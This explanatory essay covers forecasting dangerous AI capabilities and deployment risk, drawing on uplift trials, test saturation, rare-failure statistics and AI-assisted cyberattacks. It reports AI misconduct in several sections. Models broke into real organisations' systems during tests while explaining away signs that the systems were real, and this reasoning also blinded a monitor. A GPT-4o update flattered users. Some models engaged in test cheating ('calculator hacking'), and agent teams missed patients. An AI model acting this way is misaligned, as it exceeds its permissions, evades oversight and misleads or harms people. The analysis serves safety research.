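Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. People with AI models also finished the cell task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They pooled the tasks after seeing the results, so this estimate deserves less weight than the main measure.

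Usage records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI help requested materials sooner but got the request right about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because beginners need to see what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more didn't do better at the cell task, and 40% never uploaded a picture.

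In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) had predicted success rates of 12% for novices with the internet and 27% for novices with AI models. They overestimated how well novices would do in general and greatly overestimated how much the models would help. They knew how well the models did on written tests, so their error was in inferring hazards from those scores.

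Still, the trial can't show that the models were harmless. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from roughly 6.6% to 12.4%. Detecting that reliably would have taken more than 300 people per group. The plausible range for the main result is 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which doesn't quite exclude the 2.5 times that Anthropic measured on written plans. The models available to participants included Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to clear a month before the trial began. The company's caution was reasonable even in light of these results.

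The study also tested skills separately instead of in one continuous project, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could all improve performance.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people in biosecurity rely too much on beginners being clumsy. They and their colleagues at the research group SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, think the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic skills. One result of the trial supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected beginners to find hard without a teacher.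 But about 93% of the group failed to complete the full sequence, so the need for tacit knowledge seems to be a weak barrier to single skills and a fairly strong one to a chain of them.

No later laboratory trial of this size and openness has tested the models of 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had strong biological safeguards partly because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His remark is a reason to expect more uplift than Hong and colleagues found, but it leaves unclear whether those trials involved laboratory work or written plans, and the gap between the two is what matters here.

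### Turning a danger level into a date

Suppose a forecaster ignores these difficulties and assumes that a model becomes dangerous at some level of a capability index. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, and the index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the danger level were 188, give or take 10 points (both numbers are invented), the forecaster would expect a model to reach it 12 months after that score, give or take 8.6 months.

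| Growth of the index | Danger level is 178 | Danger level is 188 | Danger level is 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3.4 months | 12 months | 20.6 months |
| 28 points a year | 1.7 months | 6 months | 10.3 months |

If the trend doubles in speed, as it nearly did in 2024, the time left before the threshold is crossed halves. A forecaster who doesn't know the danger level or the trend's future speed has to allow for anything from 1.7 to 20.6 months.

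A margin of ten points either way is also optimistic. With that margin, a forecaster would say that the danger begins somewhere between two models as far apart as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Experts predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' trial so badly that it isn't clear anyone can do even that well.

A forecast might reflect the uncertainty better by giving a chance per month instead of a date. If the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 178 to 198, then once the best model passes 178, each month of ordinary progress adds about 6 percentage points to the chance that it has crossed the danger level. At double speed, each month adds about 12 points. Such a forecast is still useful to a government, but it assumes that the index rises smoothly and that the danger depends on the index alone.

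The danger probably does not depend on the index alone. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was comparable to Anthropic's larger Fable 5 on many ordinary tasks but lagged behind on cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. Two models with the same index score can therefore be on different sides of a threshold, and a model trained without this precaution could cross the threshold at a lower score than any earlier model did.

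Even looking back, it's hard to say when models crossed the lower biological threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. About 11 months later, according to *CB Threat Models*, the company concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1, a threshold worded much like the 2025 one. The crossing may have happened with either model, with one in between, or before Opus 4. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen by about 13 points between the two verdicts. If the company can't date the crossing more precisely with the finished models in hand, forecasters are unlikely to do so in advance.

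### The verdicts of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic no longer treated the lower threshold, CB-1, as an open question for its strongest models. In July it had treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it judged the model to be short of CB-2. It also treated Opus 5.5, released in September, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. "Treated as" means that Anthropic applied the safeguards that go with the threshold, which is weaker than finding that a model has the ability.

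The higher threshold has been harder to judge. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 came next, with the uncertainty already described. In November, the company again judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November verdict but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. Research on sudden gains makes this doubt reasonable, because testing Mythos 5.2 provides warning about the next model only if ability grows gradually from one to the other. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

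Mowshowitz had been harsher earlier in the year. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the safety level Anthropic had chosen for that model, but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Nothing in the verdicts since then has proved him right about the answers, but the growing uncertainty Anthropic reports fits his complaint about the process.

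A similar disagreement arose over the threshold for automating AI research. In July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross it, because the model wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and had not dramatically accelerated their work. METR later studied Anthropic's mid-July models with extensive access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

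Almost four months after the date in question, an expert evaluator with private evidence and finished models to examine still answered only "plausible". Much of the difficulty comes from the word "dramatic". METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from almost none to nearly threefold.

### Tests that models have outgrown

If a model can't solve simplified versions of a dangerous task, it very probably can't do the real one, provided the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed. A test that the model finds easy can't rule out danger, because a model that gets everything right might be slightly or enormously better than the test requires.

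The benchmark formula behind capability indexes shows how quickly a test stops distinguishing between models as they improve. On the hypothetical hard benchmark from earlier, which has a difficulty of 150, a model with an ability of 170 should score 98.2% and one with an ability of 190 should score 99.97%. On a test of 100 questions, the first would usually miss one or two and the second none. If two or three of the questions contain mistakes, nobody can tell the models apart by their scores, although the 20-point gap between them represents about 17 months of progress.

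This has already happened to some of the tests that matter most for safety. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, and that the company kept its rating of that risk at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and concluded that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks alone.

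METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses its staff had noticed in the model, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. It also used background information about trends, which suggested that Mythos 5 was a roughly normal step forward. Falling back on trends is sensible when the tests are no longer enough, but it brings back the problem that testing was supposed to solve, which is that trends can break.

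A perfect score on written biology questions doesn't show that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either. Hong and colleagues found little benefit from models that did very well on such questions. Once models outgrow these tests, evaluators have to rely more heavily on expert opinion to judge whether they are dangerous.

It matters, then, how much of the case for safety rests on what models can't do. In METR's October review of a different part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

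The review was fairly light, drawing only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says the company made no redactions and no conclusion changed. The review's argument is simple enough to check without inside access. If a model is safe mainly because its ability is limited, that reason will stop holding as its ability grows, and nobody can say when.

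### Margins instead of dates

A developer would not need to forecast the date of the crossing if it set a warning level safely below the danger level, tested often, and acted when a model reached the warning level. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need to know the exact load at which a bridge would collapse, only that the permitted load is well below it.

For this to work, the margin has to exceed what a model could gain between two tests. The developer also needs time to respond, and the tests have some error:

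warning level = lowest plausible danger level − fastest plausible growth × (time between tests + time to respond) − test error

In the invented example, the lowest plausible danger level is 178. Suppose the developer tests every three months, needs two months to put safeguards in place and allows for growth of 28 points a year. Scores could then rise 11.7 points in the five months between one test and the safeguards that follow the next. The error in Epoch's score for o3 was about 2.5 points either way. Subtracting both amounts from 178 gives a warning level of about 164, and the best public model is already ten points above it.

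With a margin, the developer doesn't need to know exactly when a model crosses the threshold, but it has to take precautions with models that may well be harmless. Anthropic's decision to keep its biological safeguards on models it judged short of CB-2 is partly a margin of this kind. Its treatment of Opus 4 in 2025 was another.

Testing more often allows a smaller margin. With monthly tests, the same calculation gives a warning level of about 168.5. Tests also have to cover models that a company uses internally before release, or the real gap between tests will be longer than it looks. METR (2026), in its June progress report, describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risk than the current standard of assessing one model when it is publicly released.

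The margin still requires a forecast, but only of how fast ability could rise over the next few months. Even that forecast can be wrong. OpenAI's models gained about 14 points on Epoch's index in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, compared with about eight at the average rate. A single dangerous ability can also rise faster than the index, and some abilities appear between one saved copy of a model and the next. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because companies have no settled way to measure that risk and training may simply teach models to do well on alignment tests.

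Margins also depend on having tests that are still hard enough for the models. If every test saturates below the warning level, a developer can't tell whether a model has reached that level. Someone has to keep writing harder tests. In its report on Mythos 5, METR wrote that METR would need to develop more of them before it could set a limit by testing alone.

Finally, somebody has to act when a model reaches the warning level. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Mowshowitz summarizes, complained in October 2026 that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point that a company should be able to correct badly worded thresholds. But a developer that decides what to do only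 after a model reaches the warning level uses up part of its margin deciding.

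## How deployment changes the risk of the same model

Even if a developer tests a model accurately and correctly judges whether it crosses each hazard threshold, the harm the model does will depend on how many requests it handles, what tools and internet access it has, which safeguards run alongside it, and whether it works alone or with other agents. The developer can change all of these after training without changing the pretraining loss, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not predict them.

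### No failures in a million tests

The number of requests matters most for rare failures. If a model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests in a row show no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A developer that runs a million tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If the model answers a billion requests a day, a rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't establish that.

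| Tests, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a billion similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The first two rows are the sizes of real public test sets. The largest of the eight sets reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts. Another has 313, and a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would pass it without a failure 73% of the time. At the bottom of the table, a developer would need to run as many tests as the model gets requests in three days to show that failures happen at most once a day.

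The last column applies only to requests similar to those tested. The public sets consist of deliberately harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary use. If one request in 10,000 is of that kind (an invented figure), the model gets 100,000 of them a day and could still give up to about 570 harmful answers a day, even after giving none in 520 tests.

The tests also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task can't replace independent trials, and that a reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of tests, because the company may have rounded it down. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing, which limits the chance that an unseen kind of failure is still common.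 In its simplest form, the rule also assumes that all inputs are independent and come from one unchanging source.

### One question asked ten thousand times

Chatbots choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it chose tokens partly at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

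Even which of two models looks safer can depend on how many times users ask the same question. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B when researchers asked each question a few times, but less safe when they asked it more than about 1,000 times.

Risk also depends on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who measures the risk of one wording precisely therefore knows little about the others. But estimates across a whole set of questions predicted the average and worst-case risk on new questions fairly well. The models were small and lacked the filters that companies put around their products, and the researchers measured harmful text, which does not always lead to harm.

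### From a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that had not yet occurred in testing. They started from a request's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A request that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The researchers can measure this by sampling many answers or by reading the model's probabilities directly.

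Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. The team found that the worst ones follow a regular pattern:

−ln(p) = c × n^(−k)

Here p is the elicitation probability of the worst request one would expect among n requests. The constants c and k come from a fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. An invented example, in which −ln(p) halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

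| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer with 1,000 test requests can measure the first two rows, while the last two are forecasts. If the developer asked each question once, it would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of these requests to forecast how likely the worst request in a larger sample was to succeed. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands.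 Most of the huge misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under 0.02.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a company to release a model it should have fixed.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

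These forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. New abilities are likely to bring new uses, so the assumption is weakest just after a big improvement, when a forecast would be most useful. The researchers also forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests takes six. They expect the method to work over that range, but this is hard to check before release.

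### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a more direct way to make test requests resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the counts with what happened after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

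The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7).

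For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that misbehavior rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But it did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't reproduce the real environment, such as the tools the model could use. If the replay had reproduced it perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports Jones and colleagues' hope that past requests are a good guide to future ones, at least for ordinary chat over a few months. But the data left out OpenAI's coding product, business customers and conversations with attached files, where much of the longer and more autonomous work happens.

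They also found that the rate of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during some of these periods, so users weren't the only cause. Even so, a forecaster who knew only which model was running would have missed much of the variation.

### Best performance and dependable performance

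Tests for hazard thresholds are meant to measure what a model can do at its best, because someone with bad intentions can keep trying until the model succeeds. Accident risk depends more on how often the model makes mistakes in everyday work. A hospital that uses a model 1,000 times a day with 99% accuracy will see about ten mistakes a day.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and 100% when they needed only one success in four tries. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on every run of every variant in a group. The weakest model had a gap of 80 points between the two measures.

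Small error rates compound over a long job, as in the 30-step answers earlier. If errors are independent, a model that is 97% accurate per step has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one strong model had got wrong, so the results understate how reliable these models are on a typical easy question. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A capability index could keep rising through gains in mathematics and code while a model still misread pictures, and a forecast based on the index would be little help in predicting accidents in work that relies on pictures.

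### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As usual in these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on July 30, and the company found a fourth in August. If the test environment had been offline as intended, the same actions would have harmed nobody outside it.

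The incidents involved seven test runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing and found no others as serious, so the rate was roughly one in 69 million. But that rate mostly reflects how rarely a model was in this situation. When the company recreated similar conditions in a simulation, including a task with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third.

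The 82% is probably too high for real use, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment. A forecaster would need both numbers:

overall failure rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it

Suppose a model fails 80% of the time in a situation that arises once in ten million tasks. Its overall rate is 0.08 failures per million tasks. If the company then gives its agents more internet access, and the situation arises once in 10,000 tasks, the same model fails 80 times per million tasks, a rate 1,000 times higher.

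The open connection only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement after finding that the models had tended to interpret or ignore evidence in ways that let them carry on. Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers replayed the transcript with unmistakable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had not anticipated this behavior, and its tests before release had never included an exercise with mixed signs of whether the systems were real and no permitted solution. Intentional internet access can also lead to unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet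 and the model took such actions online.

Anthropic tested its production filters on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found they would have blocked all three. A separate monitor, designed to review transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

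### Agents in teams

A company can also put several copies of one model to work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else costs $1,445 per patient on average.

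With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. There the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from a test of a single agent or from a team's result on a different task.

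Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix the problem after noticing it. Each coder mostly did its assigned part. These three behaviors explained about 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of it in the recommender task.

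Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and having the manager write a safety document at the start.

The "safety gap" needs careful interpretation because the study set two goals that could not both be met. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less, so some of the gap reflects a different tradeoff between safety and cost. The study also covered only Claude models. Still, the size of the gap depended on how the work was divided, which makes forecasting harder. When customers organize the agents themselves, the developer may not know how the tasks are split.

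### An update that passed its checks

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on the company's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and went ahead with the release.

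By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The flattery wasn't rare, but the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. In effect, OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same signal that had probably helped cause the problem.

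The loss didn't predict this either, because the update came from new post-training. OpenAI writes that many more people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in that advice than in a recipe. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a small shift in the default tone could affect a very large number of them within days.

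### What the developer controls

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to forecast all this, because it sets many of the conditions itself. It can release a model to a few users first, watch what happens, add safeguards and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

Suppose a model fails 3 times in a million requests, about the highest rate that remains plausible after a million tests without a failure. If the developer releases it to 0.1% of its traffic, or a million requests a day, it should expect about three failures on the first day, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the developer notices a failure and stops the release, it avoids the 3,000 failures a day expected under a full release.

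Noticing failures is the difficult part. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the developer needs about ten days to have the same 95% chance of catching one, and about 30 failures will have happened by then. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was a staged release, and it failed because nobody was measuring the right thing. Monitors can also have blind spots, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5.

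Jones and colleagues suggest also using their method during deployment. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far to gauge how close the model is to an unwanted behavior, and keep updating the forecast as real requests come in. The forecast would then rely less on the assumption that test requests resemble real ones, because it would be based on real requests.

Staged release makes harm easier to limit but not easier to predict. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update within about five days, but it hadn't foreseen the problem. Withdrawing a model after harm appears may be good enough when the harm is mild. It works less well when nobody can reverse the harm, and it is impossible once the developer has published the model's parameters.

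A trial release can also miss the rarest failures because, like a test, it covers too few requests. Suppose a severe failure happens once in 100 million requests. A ten-day trial at a million requests a day would have only about a 10% chance of including one. After a full release at a billion requests a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

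## How attackers, defenders and ordinary users change the outcome

Harm also depends on people whom the developer can't test. For deliberate misuse, a rough formula is:

expected harm = number of people who try × attempts by each × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

Tests for hazard thresholds mostly help estimate an attacker's chance of success. How many people try depends on who wants to do damage, and how often they try depends largely on what each attempt costs them. Defenders can lower both the chance of success and the damage. To estimate the harm a model adds, a forecaster also has to subtract the harm the same people would have done without it.

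### The price of an attempt

Suppose a criminal can earn $2,000 by breaking into a small company and selling its data, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. An average attempt then brings in $20. Whether the company is worth attacking depends on the cost (all the numbers are invented):

| Who attacks | Chance of success | Average income per attempt | Cost per attempt | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
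| Skilled hacker | 1% | $20 | $100 | −$80 |
| AI agent | 1% | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| AI agent, after the company fixes its basic weaknesses | 0.1% | $2 | $5 | −$3 |

The agent succeeds no more often than the hacker, so a test comparing their success rates would show no new ability. But the criminal now has a reason to attack every company of this kind. The company can still protect itself with ordinary security measures, because if they cut the success rate to one in a thousand, even a $5 attempt loses money.

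On November 24, 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a similar change in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using programs that let a language model run hacking tools largely by itself. These programs were originally built to help security teams test their own defenses. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

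The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that a typical attacker could already get the tools. The programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. A hazard threshold based on whether a model lets people do things they couldn't do before would miss most of these advantages.

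Japanese companies were once difficult targets for foreign hackers because of the language. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes a wave of attacks there partly to AI removing that obstacle. This is a small outlet's explanation rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. An ability as harmless as good translation can make attacks easier, and lists of dangerous abilities are unlikely to include it.

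Motives matter as much as costs. Many people already make a living from stolen data, and they would adopt a cheaper method immediately. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, forecasts that AI will leave hostile actors' goals largely unchanged while making their work faster, larger in scale and more efficient. Far fewer people want to release a pathogen, and in the biology trial novices with AI did no better overall than novices with the ordinary internet. Forecasters can extrapolate from statistics on common crimes, but a forecast about such a small group is fragile because one capable and determined person could change the result.

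The agency's remark that the attacks weren't novel describes what it had seen by late November and is not a forecast. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which it warns that progress in the strongest models changes the risk for every organization. The remark and the warning can both be true, since most criminals were using cheaper and weaker models than the best ones.

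### Counting the rise in Japan

The most detailed public numbers about this rise come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. In the autumn the commission released preliminary statistics on these leaks for the first time. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, gives most of the figures, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the number for September.

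| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorized access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 | 52 |

The commission received 2,094 reports between April 1 and October 16, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year. At face value, the daily rate rose about fivefold between September and October.

Attackers did not necessarily become five times as active. Many companies share the same cloud services, so a single attack on a provider can produce a report from each of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes a November 13 intrusion at the software company Plaid that led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that one attack would add more reports than the commission had received from April 1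 to October 16.

Companies also report breaches when they discover them, which may be long after the attack. Once breaches are in the news, more companies check their records, and some will find intrusions from months earlier. However, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher. The widely quoted total of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once. The published counts don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and Nippon.com writes only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved it.

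A private survey by MM Research Institute counted 237 data breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of outsourced services such as email distribution. Until the summer, such providers had fewer than ten a month. The institute must count differently from the commission, which received more than three times as many reports in half a month. But one attack that affects many customers can't explain the rise among the providers themselves, so the October increase was real and large. AI is a good candidate for the cause because the NCSC saw a rise at about the same time in another country, but neither set of Japanese numbers measures how much of the increase was due to AI.

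### The PHP flaws of October

PHP is a programming language used on a very large number of web servers. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, found with the help of AI, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Newspapers and security companies called the flaws PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and the trade press wrote about a "Black October".

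The fixes came on October 21, after attackers' first attempts but before any known success. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates those attempts to October 17. CrowdSec, which sells protection for websites, reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that it switched on a filter for the attack on October 21 and blocked the first request 24 minutes later. The official fix came three hours and 23 minutes after that.

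Millions of attempts to exploit the PHP bug followed. On October 22, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks had gone offline, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. A day later, dozens of experts gave Greig (2026) the same account for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, and the security company Sophos had withdrawn a report of a successful attack. By October 26, CrowdSec had seen attempts from 1,187 internet addresses, with about 130 new ones a day and no sign of growth.

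Successful attacks seemed absent partly because they were reported late. On October 29, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described at least six successful attacks seen by the security company GreyNoise and a separate campaign uncovered by another company, Dream. Most of that campaign took place on October 23 and 24, while experts were still saying that no attacks had worked.

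In Dream's account, the damage depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) and narrowed it first to about 5,000 and then to the 240 that suited the attack program and were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea. The attacker got into 24 of these. On 22, the attacker only left a hidden way back in. The other two seemed to belong to one organization affiliated with the US government, where the attacker went on to collect passwords, private keys and a map of the internal network. A test of the attack program would count all 24 as equal successes, although nearly all the known damage came from two.

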